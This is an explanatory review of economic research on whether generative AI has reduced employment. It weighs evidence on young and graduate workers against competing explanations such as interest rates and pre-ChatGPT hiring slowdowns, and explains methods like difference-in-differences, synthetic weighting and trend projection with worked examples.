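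The decline comes from reduced hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears at a firm that did not employ them the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from a firm. Since 2022, separation rates for young workers have fallen at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in less exposed ones. Hiring rates have also fallen, but more in exposed jobs.

Reduced hiring is weaker evidence about the cause, because a general hiring slowdown might not affect both groups equally. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. A hiring freeze would keep many of them out altogether, whereas many 23-year-olds in less exposed jobs would already have been working for years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that employment also diverged in jobs that do not require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, where the two groups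 start work at more similar ages. This makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to the hiring slowdown.

In a comparison of states grouped by use of Claude relative to the size of the workforce, employment of young people in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19 percent in the states with the highest use and by the least in the states with the lowest. A harmful effect of AI would produce this pattern, but so could a technology slump, if the states that use Claude most also have the most technology firms. Removing those firms from the national sample makes little difference to the main result, which counts against that explanation.

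Finally, the researchers had a language model rate how much each of 7,514 job titles relies on textbook knowledge and how much on knowledge gained through practice. Young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely heavily on textbook knowledge. This fits the researchers' theory of why AI would affect beginners first, but the relationship loses statistical significance once they account for the share of graduates in each occupation. The finding therefore adds little to the evidence that graduate jobs as a whole have done badly.

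### Government records

ADP's clients are not a random sample of employers, and a young person who joins a firm outside the sample disappears from the data. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) avoids relying on one company's clients by using government records that link workers to their employers. It scores each combination of industry and state, such as software publishing in Texas, by its exposure to AI, then compares more exposed combinations with less exposed ones. Programmers and receptionists in the same industry and state therefore get the same score, which probably makes the estimated effect of AI smaller than it would be if exposure were measured by occupation.

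Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, regression-adjusted employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the most exposed fifth of these combinations, while employment in less exposed industries was stable. As in the Stanford study, the main cause was reduced hiring. The link between exposure and falling employment also appears in most sectors, although a few sectors dominate the most exposed group.

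By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but this did not mean young people had regained the lost jobs. If an industry with 1,000 young workers hires 400 a year, its hiring rate is 40 percent. If its young workforce shrinks to 880, it needs only 352 hires a year to have the same rate.

Tucker also tested how much of the decline changes in interest rates could explain. Highly exposed industries are not especially sensitive to unexpected changes in monetary policy, and such changes may account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment through the second quarter of 2025. That would be at most 3 points of the 12 percent, leaving at least 9 to explain. Tucker found no evidence that monetary policy explains the rapid drop in hiring.

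Hiring of young people fell abruptly right after ChatGPT's release, even compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries. This supports the case that AI was a cause, but the drop was surprisingly fast, since few firms could have built the technology into their work within a few months. Some employers may have stopped recruiting in anticipation of what AI would do. Part of the drop may also have had causes that were already at work in 2022, and Tucker's triple-difference estimates show some earlier shifts in trend around the start of the pandemic.

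### Following graduates instead of jobs

Counting workers by occupation or industry cannot show what happens to people who fail to get an exposed job. A computer science graduate who works in a café because no software company is hiring counts as a loss to an exposed occupation and a gain to a less exposed one. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing college majors, scoring each by the exposure of the jobs its recent graduates usually took before chatbots were widespread. The computer science graduate keeps the same high score when she works in the café, and her lower pay counts as part of the outcome.

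In the version the Census Bureau released in September 2026, *Graduating into Disruption* reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the most exposed new graduates and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. This shift may explain why the Stanford researchers found little difference in base pay between exposed and less exposed jobs. They measured what each job pays, which can stay the same while fewer graduates get the job.

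However, comparing recent graduates with other groups gives a more reassuring result. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national household survey to compare unemployment among recent graduates with that of older graduates and of young people without degrees. They found no significant relative increase for recent graduates in the summer of 2026, even when they included people who want a job but do not count as unemployed.

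These findings can be reconciled. The graduate in the café has a job, so the unemployment rate does not reflect her lower earnings. Fairlie and Wu also consider recent graduates as a whole. If the most exposed majors produced a fifth of graduates and the others were unaffected, a 5-point fall in employment among the exposed graduates would lower the overall rate by only 1 point, which a survey could easily miss. Fairlie and Wu's result is still good evidence against a large rise in unemployment among graduates in general.

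### Building a better-matched comparison group

The Stanford study and the Census study of industries both found pre-trends. One response is to give more weight to members of the comparison group whose past resembles the exposed group's. Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2018) developed a way to do this automatically in *Synthetic Difference in Differences*.

Suppose the invented town from earlier also has 1,000 printing press operators. AI mostly cannot do their work, but like copywriters, they depend on advertising.

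| Occupation | Change in the two years before AI | Change in the two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Copywriters | −50 | −100 |
| Care assistants | +30 | +40 |
| Press operators | −70 | −50 |

A plain average of the two comparison occupations falls by 20 before AI, which is a poor match for the copywriters' 50. A mix of 20 percent care assistants and 80 percent press operators matches exactly:

0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × (−70) = −50

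After AI arrives, the same mix changes by

0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × (−50) = −32

The estimated effect is therefore −100 − (−32) = −68 copywriting jobs. The plain average would have given −95, and care assistants alone gave −140.

The full method uses many occupations and periods, and penalises putting all the weight on a few occupations. The weighted comparison group must move in parallel with the exposed group before the treatment date, but it need not be the same size. The method also weights earlier periods, favouring those that best predict how the comparison group fared later. For example, if the first months of the pandemic are a poor guide to later years, they get little weight. Finally, the method uses these weights in an ordinary difference-in-differences calculation.

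The weights can change an estimate a lot. Arkhangelsky and colleagues re-examined a rise in California's cigarette tax, using 38 other states as the comparison group. With plain difference-in-differences, the estimated drop in annual sales was 27.4 packs per person, but sales in California and the other states had clearly not moved in parallel before the tax rose. With the weights, the estimated drop was 13.4 packs.

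Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) applied the method to AI in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*. They used monthly US survey data from January 2010 to August 2025 and scored each occupation by the share of its tasks that appear in conversations with Claude. They treated occupations with scores above the median as exposed from ChatGPT's release, and built a separate weighted comparison group for each exposed occupation.

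| Estimated effect on exposed occupations | Plain difference-in-differences | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | +1.2 percentage points | +0.2 percentage points |
| Weekly earnings, in 2010 dollars | about +$95 | +$89 |

Matching matters for the unemployment result because the two groups had clearly different trends before ChatGPT. Most of the apparent harm disappears when the comparison occupations have a similar history. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI raised pay without systematically changing unemployment.

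This is consistent with the evidence on young workers, because a loss confined to people under 26 may not show up in averages across all ages. The survey also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked does not count towards any occupation's unemployment rate.

The earnings result is less secure. Between December 2022 and August 2025, weekly earnings rose by $105 in the more exposed half of occupations and by about $60 in the other half, a difference of only about $45. Part of that difference may come from a change in the survey. Until April 2024 it recorded very high earnings as $2,884 a week, and since then it has used the average for the top 3 percent of earners. This change would raise recorded pay most in well-paid occupations, which tend to be more exposed. Recorded earnings in exposed occupations rose sharply in 2024 and 2025. Chen and colleagues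 mention the change but describe no correction for it.

Hiring fewer beginners would also raise average pay, even if no one got a raise, but this effect is probably small. If people under 26 were a tenth of an occupation and earned $600 a week while everyone else earned $1,000, a 19 percent fall in their number would raise the average by about $7.

Weighting can match occupations only on their past. If the interest-rate rises of 2022 hurt exposed occupations in a way that no earlier shock had, two occupations with identical histories could still have diverged without AI, and the estimated effect of ChatGPT would include that difference.

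## The case for starting from trends that predate ChatGPT

Another way to deal with differing histories is to extend the exposed jobs' own earlier trend and count only departures from it as effects of AI. Demand for workers in exposed jobs began to fall in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, so something else started the decline. Unless that cause stopped in November, it also explains part of what happened next.

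The simplest version of this baseline is

outcome without AI = level at the treatment date + earlier monthly change × months since

If an occupation was losing 10 jobs a month before ChatGPT and has lost 12 a month since, we would attribute 2 of the 12 to AI if we assume the earlier trend would have continued, but all 12 if we assume employment would have held steady. On this view, AI may have made an existing decline worse, but anyone who blames AI has to show that the decline sped up or that its earlier cause had ended.

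### Unemployment claims

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, looked for such a change in American unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025. The records include the broad occupation in which each claimant last worked. The researchers combined them with employment figures to estimate each occupation's unemployment risk, meaning the chance that a worker in it would be claiming benefits in a given month. They scored the AI exposure of 22 broad occupations by averaging the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. The scores ranged from 0.07 for construction to 0.74 for computing and mathematics.

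Unemployment risk is typically 20 to 80 percent lower in occupations more exposed to AI than in less exposed ones. This advantage grew during the pandemic, when many exposed workers could work from home, and then shrank sharply from early 2022. It disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. In the most exposed occupations, risk began rising from a low point in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. If AI were the main cause of the rise, risk should have kept rising as more firms adopted AI.

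GitHub's Copilot, an earlier AI product that completes computer code, came too late to have started the decline. It became publicly available in June 2022, but risk had begun rising early that year. Frank and colleagues point out that risk also rose in office support, architecture and law, where a coding tool would have had little effect.

The researchers also ran an algorithm that looks for abrupt changes in a series without being given a treatment date. It found breaks in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022 in all five exposure groups. In the three most exposed groups it found another between April and June 2023, after which risk flattened or fell. These dates are weaker evidence than they seem because the algorithm had to leave at least twelve months between breaks. Most of the breaks are exactly twelve months apart, so the rule may have determined some of the dates. The algorithm could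 not have placed a break in November 2022 after placing one that April, even if risk had changed abruptly in November.

Frank and colleagues ran a series of regressions on unemployment risk to test whether interest rates could explain the pattern. In one, they let the effect of exposure change when ChatGPT came out but not when interest rates changed. The estimated post-ChatGPT effect was 0.261 on a base-10 logarithmic scale and highly significant, meaning that risk in a fully exposed occupation rose by 82 percent relative to an unexposed one (10^0.261 ≈ 1.82). When they also let the effect of exposure vary with the interest rate, the estimate fell to −0.110 and was no longer statistically significant.

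A simpler regression without any ChatGPT term shows how much interest rates could explain. It estimates that a fully exposed occupation's risk, as a fraction of an unexposed one's, is

10^(−0.467 + 0.075 × interest rate in percent)

Exposed workers' risk is 66 percent lower at a rate of zero, but only 19 percent lower at a rate of 5 percent. The rise in rates could therefore account for most of the lost advantage without any contribution from AI.

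However, the regression has very little data on high interest rates without ChatGPT, because the Federal Reserve's main rate exceeded 3 percent in only two months before the release, October and November 2022. Rates were also near zero in 2020 and 2021, when remote work protected exposed jobs, so some of the apparent effect of interest rates may be due to the end of the pandemic. Frank and colleagues say that their regressions do not identify causes. Their central point is that the two explanations are hard to separate, which is also a problem for any study that dates AI's arrival to November 2022. Their result undermines the evidence that AI did harm, but it does not show that AI had no effect.

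### Graduates who started before ChatGPT

Unemployment insurance records miss most of the people in the Stanford payroll result, because new graduates who have never held a job usually cannot claim. Frank and colleagues therefore also used LinkedIn profiles to follow each graduating class into work. For each month they calculated

gap = 100 × (class's share of exposed jobs started − its share of all jobs started) / its share of all jobs started

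If the class of 2022 took 10 percent of all the jobs that graduates started in a month but only 8 percent of the most exposed ones, its gap would be −20 percent.

The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed nearly identical paths in their first two years after graduation. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse at getting the jobs most exposed to AI, both before and after ChatGPT came out, and its release made little difference to either class. They were also under-represented in well-paid jobs, at least as clearly. This suggests that the market for graduates was weak in general, and that the weakness showed up in exposed jobs because those tend to be graduate jobs.

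Frank and colleagues traced one apparent harm after ChatGPT to the end date of their data. Graduates who took exposed jobs had usually found work faster than their classmates, but in the classes of 2023 and 2024 they appeared to take longer. The data ended in December 2024, which gave recent classes less time to find work. When Frank and colleagues counted only jobs started within twelve months of May in the graduation year, exposed graduates in the class of 2023 were again faster than their classmates.

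The study also used course syllabuses to estimate how much of each graduate's education covered tasks that AI can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more of this coursework found jobs slightly faster, which is hard to explain if AI had made their skills worthless. But students choose their courses, and those who took more of this coursework may have differed in other ways.

Frank and colleagues name several forces already affecting exposed jobs in 2022. Interest rates were rising, technology firms were reversing their pandemic hiring, and employers were reorganising remote work. A change in American tax law also required firms to spread the deduction for software developers' salaries over five years instead of taking it at once. The researchers do not claim any one of these was decisive.

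### What a hiring freeze does to young workers

Job advertisements are a better guide than employment to when demand for workers changed, because a firm that stops hiring shrinks only as people leave. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, used more than 238 million American advertisements that the data company Lightcast collected between September 2019 and August 2025. Vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. On this account, the fall in employment that the Stanford researchers date from November was the delayed result of a hiring slowdown that began more than six months earlier.

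Both economists work for Google, which has a commercial interest in showing that AI does not destroy jobs. But *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a Liberty Street Economics article by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, applied a different exposure measure to Lightcast's job advertisements. According to Frank and colleagues, it also found that the relative decline in exposed jobs predated ChatGPT.

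Iscenko and Curto Millet add that firms could not have replaced workers with AI as fast as employment fell. Almost half of the employment decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for companies, until that August, and at the end of the year fewer than 10 percent of large American businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

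Tucker's abrupt drop in hiring could suggest that employers stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment by Eduard Brüll and colleagues that counts against this explanation. In the experiment, employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities came to believe it could automate more white-collar work, but they did not change their hiring plans accordingly.

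A general hiring slowdown could also explain why the damage appears mainly among young workers. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. Suppose there are 100 at each age, and employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year. Everyone gets a year older, and those who turn 66 retire.

| Age group | Before the freeze | One year later | Change |
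|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | 400 | 300 | −25% |
| 26–30 | 500 | 500 | 0% |
| All ages | 4,400 | 4,300 | −2% |

The 100 workers who were 25 have moved into the next age group, and no 22-year-olds have replaced them. Every older group loses 100 people to ageing but gains 100 from the group below. The youngest group therefore shrinks by a quarter, even though employers treated workers of all ages alike.

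This weakens the triple difference, which relies on the assumption that a slump in exposed occupations would hurt older workers as much as younger ones. If employers respond to the slump by freezing hiring, it will hurt mainly younger workers, even if AI didn't cause it.

A freeze of equal depth everywhere would shrink the youngest group in all occupations, so the argument also needs hiring to have fallen more in exposed jobs. Suppose employers hire 80 percent fewer 22-year-olds than usual for exposed jobs and 20 percent fewer for the rest. After a year, the youngest group is 20 percent smaller in exposed jobs and 5 percent smaller in the others, a relative decline of

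1 − 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.16

or 16 percent. Iscenko and Curto Millet say that the slowdown was indeed steepest in exposed jobs. They also found that advertisements for junior and senior roles in the most exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel. If employers were using AI to replace beginners in particular, junior advertisements should have fallen faster.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the rate at which workers age out of the youngest group has not changed meaningfully. This does not answer the argument, because in the example a quarter of the youngest group turns 26 each year with or without a freeze, and the freeze changes how many workers replace them. Their evidence that employment also diverged among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that do not need a degree is more useful. They also warn that AI may make job advertisements less reliable by leading employers to post more jobs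 that they have little intention of filling.

The timing of the gap is also hard to explain with a single freeze. In the example, hiring returns to normal after a year, but the youngest group stays 25 percent smaller until the workers who weren't hired would have turned 26, and then recovers. The gap opens quickly and then stays the same size, whereas the Stanford gap was still growing between July 2025 and June 2026, more than three years after vacancies peaked. For the ageing argument to explain this, hiring for exposed jobs must have stayed unusually low for years. The arithmetic explains why weak hiring hurts the young, but it can't show whether AI kept hiring weak.

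### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tests for disruption across the whole economy. It tracks how far the mix of occupations has moved from its starting point, using a dissimilarity index:

index = ½ × the sum of the absolute changes in each occupation's share of employment

Suppose three occupations start with 40, 40 and 20 percent of workers and end with 36, 41 and 23 percent. The changes are 4, 1 and 3 points, and the index is 4, the smallest percentage of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the original mix. The baseline is the pace of change in earlier periods, including when computers and the internet spread.

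Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that the mix changed only marginally faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than in those earlier periods. Aigazine, an online magazine, puts the difference from the early internet years at about one point. It adds that the lab also started the count in January 2021, January 2022 and July 2022. These earlier starting dates can show whether the change sped up only after ChatGPT arrived. The researchers say it sped up before then, so AI may not be the main cause.

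Later updates have been similar. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the lab's data still largely showed stability. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment. Changes in the occupational mix had not clearly followed the spread of AI either.

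This is good evidence against mass displacement, but the effect that the Stanford researchers describe could be too small to show up in the index. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of their sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed quintiles, so the young exposed group is at most about 6 percent of all workers. A 19 percent shortfall in that group is only about 1 percent of the workforce. Even if AI caused all of it and every missing worker took a less exposed job, the index would rise by about one point in three and a half years. The Yale researchers acknowledge that their method would detect widespread disruption but might miss smaller effects.

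Comparing AI with earlier technologies also makes its effect harder to detect. The internet changed the mix of occupations too, so the early internet years do not show how fast the mix would change without a major new technology. If AI has changed the mix as much as the internet had at the same stage, the two periods will look alike even though AI's effect is real.

### The dispute over interest rates

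Iscenko and Curto Millet think the main cause of the decline was the Federal Reserve, which in March 2022 began its most aggressive series of interest rate rises in forty years. Higher rates discourage firms from borrowing to expand, and exposed workers are concentrated in industries that may be especially sensitive to higher rates. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. Vacancies in exposed jobs also fell further during the hiring slowdown of early 2020, when generative AI cannot have been responsible.

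Both sides cite research by Gregor Zens, Maximilian Böck and Thomas Zörner (2020), who estimated how employment in different occupations responds to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the finding that such changes disproportionately affect workers whose tasks are easy to automate. The Stanford researchers obtained the occupational data at the Google economists' suggestion and came to the opposite conclusion. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) explain that jobs more exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is highly sensitive to rates and has little exposure to AI.

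Both readings could be correct, because the work that was easy to automate before 2020 differs from the work a language model can do. Much routine factory work, for example, was easy to automate but can't be done by a language model. The Stanford comparison is more relevant here because it uses scores for language models.

The Stanford researchers then controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The table gives the percentage-point difference in employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds between the most and least exposed quintiles.

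| Firms in the sample | No control | Controlling for interest-rate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Present since 2018 | −17.9 | −17.8 |
| Present since 2021 | −19.3 | −17.4 |

The control for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap in the main sample and removes about a tenth of it in the other. If the control is a good one, interest rates explain very little of the gap.

The control for interest-rate sensitivity may be a poor one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the sensitivity estimates come from policy changes before 2020 and mostly reflect how interest rates affect industries that produce goods. They may not capture how the 2022 rate rises affected software, finance or consulting. The data also use broad occupational categories and do not distinguish young workers from older ones. If the control misses the sensitivity that mattered in 2022, adding it will barely change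 the estimated effect of AI, even if interest rates caused the whole decline.

The Stanford regressions that adjust for shocks to individual firms avoid some of this problem, and in them the relative decline among the most exposed young workers became significant only in 2024. The researchers accept that the declines before 2024 probably had other causes, at least in part. This concedes much to Iscenko and Curto Millet about the early period, but their timing argument does not explain the later decline. Interest rates could still explain some of that decline if firms responded by cutting beginners in exposed jobs more than other staff.

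The best evidence that interest rates aren't the whole explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates began to fall. Frank and colleagues' simpler regression implies that exposed workers should regain some of their advantage when rates fall. A drop from 5 to 4 percent should take their unemployment risk from 19 percent below that of unexposed workers to 32 percent below. Unemployment risk and young people's employment are different measures, and firms may be slow to start hiring again, but the gap was still widening in June 2026, about 21 months after the Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024. Tucker's separate estimate that monetary policy explains at most a quarter of the fall in young people's employment also suggests that something else was involved.

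Frank and colleagues reply that the Stanford gap has widened gradually instead of jumping in November 2022, which fits a decline with earlier origins. Since firms have adopted AI gradually, the gradual widening fits equally well with AI slowly reducing demand for beginners, though it does count against the idea that ChatGPT transformed hiring overnight.

### Where projecting a trend works well

The same method has given a much clearer answer about scientific writing. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, used it to estimate how many scientific abstracts had been through a language model. They measured how often each word appeared in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, then projected its frequency in 2024 from the years before chatbots were widespread:

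expected in 2024 = frequency in 2022 + 2 × (frequency in 2022 − frequency in 2021)

The projection for a word that was becoming rarer stayed at its 2022 frequency. Suppose instead that a word rose from 1.0 percent of abstracts in 2021 to 1.1 percent in 2022. Its projected frequency for 2024 is 1.3 percent. If it actually appears in 4.3 percent, the excess is 3 percentage points, so at least 3 percent of abstracts contain the word because of something new.

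Kobak and colleagues combined many such words and estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5 percent of 2024 abstracts. This is a minimum because an AI-edited abstract may contain none of the words. The method requires only a good guess at how scientists would otherwise have written, without a list of AI users or a sample of text known to be AI-written.

That projection is unusually reliable here because the frequency of an ordinary word changes slowly, so a two-year projection is unlikely to be far off. Kobak and colleagues also applied the method to earlier years, when it picked out words such as "Ebola" and "Zika", which had obvious reasons to become more common. In 2024 most of the excess words were matters of style, such as "delves" and "showcasing". An epidemic or a new field of research would not make biomedical authors suddenly write "delves" more often, but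 chatbots use the word a lot. Some authors may have picked up these words from reading AI-written text, but that too would be an effect of AI.

### When projection fails

Employment in 2022 was much less predictable. Suppose employers advertise 1,000 vacancies a month for an occupation exposed to AI in April 2022, and the number then falls by 50 each month, reaching 650 in November. A straight-line projection gives zero vacancies in December 2023. If employers actually advertise 500 that month, we would have to conclude that AI created 500 vacancies, which is absurd. If the fall would have levelled off at 650 without AI, then AI eliminated 150, but we can't tell from the earlier trend when the fall would have ended.

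How much of the earlier decline to carry forward depends on what caused it. A fall that reverses a pandemic boom should stop when the boom is gone, and in the Stanford data the most exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by late 2022. A fall caused by rising interest rates should last longer, since rates kept rising into 2023. Frank and colleagues establish that the decline started early, but they do not identify its cause, so their evidence cannot be used to decide how much of it to carry forward.

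A projection can also hide a gradual effect if researchers estimate the trend from a period in which AI was already reducing demand. Starting the projection earlier avoids this but makes it longer, so small errors in the slope accumulate. An error of half a percentage point a year grows to 2 points after four years, as large as many of the effects economists are looking for.

In their study of recent graduates, Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers instead of committing to a treatment date. This also removes the usual seasonal rise in graduate unemployment. They suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which workplaces used AI widely enough for its effects on graduates to be detectable, but they found no spike that summer. However, if AI was already keeping graduates out of work in 2024 and 2025, the earlier summers include some of the harm, and the lack of a spike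 shows only that the harm did not suddenly get worse in 2026.

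## The case for comparing AI users with non-users

If AI is replacing workers, the effect should be largest where people actually use AI, so some researchers compare users with non-users. Exposure scores and earlier trends don't show whether a particular employer uses AI. Exposure scores measure what AI could do in a job, and earlier trends describe what was happening before it arrived.

This approach can compare two accountancy firms in the same month, one with AI and one without. Both face the same economy and demand for accountants. If junior jobs are disappearing just as fast at the firm without AI, something other than AI is probably responsible.

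Exposure is also an imperfect guide to who uses AI. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,000 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. Workers in more exposed occupations used AI more, but managers used it more than their exposure scores predicted, and office and administrative staff used it less. A comparison based on exposure counts office staff as affected even if they have never used a chatbot.

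### The Danish surveys

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) is the most detailed study of users. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, the researchers invited 115,000 Danish workers in eleven highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, journalists and teachers, to answer questions about chatbots. About 25,000 replied each time. The first survey covered ChatGPT, and the second covered all chatbots and employers' efforts to promote or restrict them. The researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

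Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users in the same occupation, by about 9 percent if their employer encouraged chatbot use and 4 percent if it did not. But they already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Once Humlum and Vestergaard subtracted the earlier gap, the estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero. For earnings, the confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 2 percent over the whole period, or 3 percent in any single month. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, had ruled out effects above 1 percent, according to FlowingData (2025).

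The result is the same for daily users and for people who say chatbots save them over an hour a day. It also holds for those who already reported using ChatGPT in the 2023 survey, whose pay had the longest time to change. None of the eleven occupations shows a significant effect, though the estimates for individual occupations are imprecise.

However, users were more likely to have changed occupation. Chatbots may have helped them enter new fields, or people may start using chatbots because they are new to a job. The surveys did not record when each person started using one, so it is hard to tell whether the chatbot use or the job change came first.

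Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workplaces. Early-career employment has fallen in several exposed Danish occupations, much as it has in the Stanford payroll data, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encourage chatbot use. Early-career workers held about 8 percent of jobs, and their share dropped by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. The confidence interval rules out an extra fall of more than a third of a point at encouraging workplaces, which make up 43 percent of the total. The researchers conclude that chatbots could account for at most

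0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points

or less than a quarter of the decline.

This upper limit assumes that AI had no effect at the other 57 percent of workplaces. Yet where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41 percent of workers had used one at work anyway, compared with 76 percent where employers encouraged it but provided no tools or training. Suppose those two rates are typical and the loss of early-career jobs is proportional to use. An extra fall of 0.33 points for 35 points more use would then imply a fall of 0.94 points if everyone used chatbots, and the total across all workplaces would be

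(0.43 × 0.76 + 0.57 × 0.41) × 0.94 = 0.53 percentage points

which is most of the decline. The central estimate is still about zero, and hiring probably depends more on an employer's plans than on whether staff have tried a chatbot. But the Danish data rule out less than the first calculation suggests.

### American firms that recruit AI staff

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, reach a different conclusion about young workers. They combined LinkedIn profiles with job advertisements from about 281,000 American firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it has ever advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into its work. To identify these firms, they searched almost 200 million advertisements for relevant keywords, then had a language model pick out the genuine integrator jobs. They found 10,433 adopters, which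 made up 3.7 percent of the firms but 16 percent of the jobs.

Junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and those that did not from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower relative to other firms. Senior employment at adopters kept growing. The junior decline came mainly from slower hiring and was concentrated in occupations with high exposure scores.

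In the May 2026 version of their paper, Hosseini and Lichtinger test several other explanations for the gap. The gap remains in a triple difference that compares juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter and allows for different trends in each sector. They also find no sign that junior jobs at adopters respond more to unexpected changes in interest rates.

The timing of the decline is harder to explain. In the 9 percent figure, a firm counts as an adopter throughout, even if it first advertised for an integrator in 2025. But the decline began in early 2023, when fewer than one in twenty of the eventual adopters had done so. In a second analysis, the researchers aligned firms by the date of their first advertisement. Junior employment showed no significant difference before that date, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was down 8 percent after eight quarters.

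This second result can explain only part of the first. By the middle of 2024, when the gap reached 9 percent, only about 40 percent of the adopters were at least two quarters past their first advertisement. Even if they had all cut junior employment by 8 percent, the average drop across all adopters would be only about 3 percent.

Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring early because they expected AI to take over junior work, though they cannot test this directly. Employers in the experiment that Frank and colleagues cite did not change their hiring plans in this way. And if firms had cut junior hiring before recruiting an integrator, the second analysis should show junior employment falling before the first advertisement. The 8 percent estimate is better evidence about AI because it measures the decline relative to the date of each firm's first advertisement, but a large part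 of the 9 percent gap remains unexplained.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Denmark | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as adoption | Workers say their employer encourages chatbots | The firm has advertised for an AI integrator |
| Share of employers | 43% | 3.7% |
| Last month of data | December 2024 | March 2025 |
| Early-career jobs at adopters, relative to others | No detectable change | About 9% lower |

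The Danish interval allows for some decline. A drop of a third of a percentage point from an 8 percent share is a relative fall of about 4 percent, which could have gone undetected, but a relative fall of 9 percent should have been visible.

The difference in period explains little of the disagreement, because the American gap had already reached 9 percent by the middle of 2024. The difference in country may matter more. Humlum and Vestergaard say that Danish firms can hire and fire about as easily as American ones and that chatbot use is similarly common, but the two economies did not have identical booms and slowdowns.

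The studies differ most in how they measure adoption. A Danish employer can encourage staff to use chatbots without reorganising any work, whereas an American firm that recruits an AI integrator is probably reorganising something. However, the Danish results are also null at workplaces that combine encouragement with company chatbots and training. The American measure misses what Hosseini and Lichtinger call "silent" adoption, in which staff use AI without any formal project. Including such firms in the comparison group should make the estimated effect too small, so silent adoption cannot explain why the American estimate is larger.

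The remaining possibility is selection, meaning that the firms that adopted AI might have cut junior hiring after 2022 even without it. American adopters had 546 employees on average, compared with 108 at other firms, and 24 percent were in the information sector, compared with 6 percent of the rest.

### What matching can repair

Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, measured this selection. They used a language model to identify listed companies that said on investor calls that they used AI. Before these companies adopted AI, their log employment was already about half a standard deviation higher than that of companies that never adopted it. If log employment follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the typical adopter was larger than about 70 percent of non-adopters.

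Difference-in-differences removes a fixed gap in size, so a size difference alone does not bias the estimate. The estimate will be biased if large firms respond differently to later events. Suppose that without AI, annual employment growth would have risen by 1 percentage point at large firms and stayed the same at small ones. If AI lowers growth by 1 point at adopters, which are mostly large, growth at the large adopters will not change. Growth at small non-adopters will not change either, so comparing the two groups will show no effect. Comparing large adopters with large non-adopters, whose growth rose by 1 point, would show the effect of AI.

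In the June 2026 version of their study, Rice and Guerrini matched 1,296 AI adopters with non-adopters in the same sector that had similar size, profits, debts and past growth. This reduced the gap in employment between the two groups from 0.51 standard deviations to 0.01. In the March version, which defined adoption more loosely, the unmatched comparison showed a 0.2-point fall in annual employment growth, statistically indistinguishable from zero. After matching, the estimated fall was 1.1 points and clearly significant.

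Matching can adjust only for differences that researchers observe. If a chief executive decides to cut costs and announces an AI programme as part of the plan, a competitor with the same accounts but no such plan is a poor guide to what would have happened without AI. Rice and Guerrini acknowledge this problem, along with the technology slump and higher interest rates after 2022. In the June version of their paper, excluding American technology companies reduced the estimated fall in employment growth from about 1.0 to 0.8 points, so the technology slump does not explain the whole fall.

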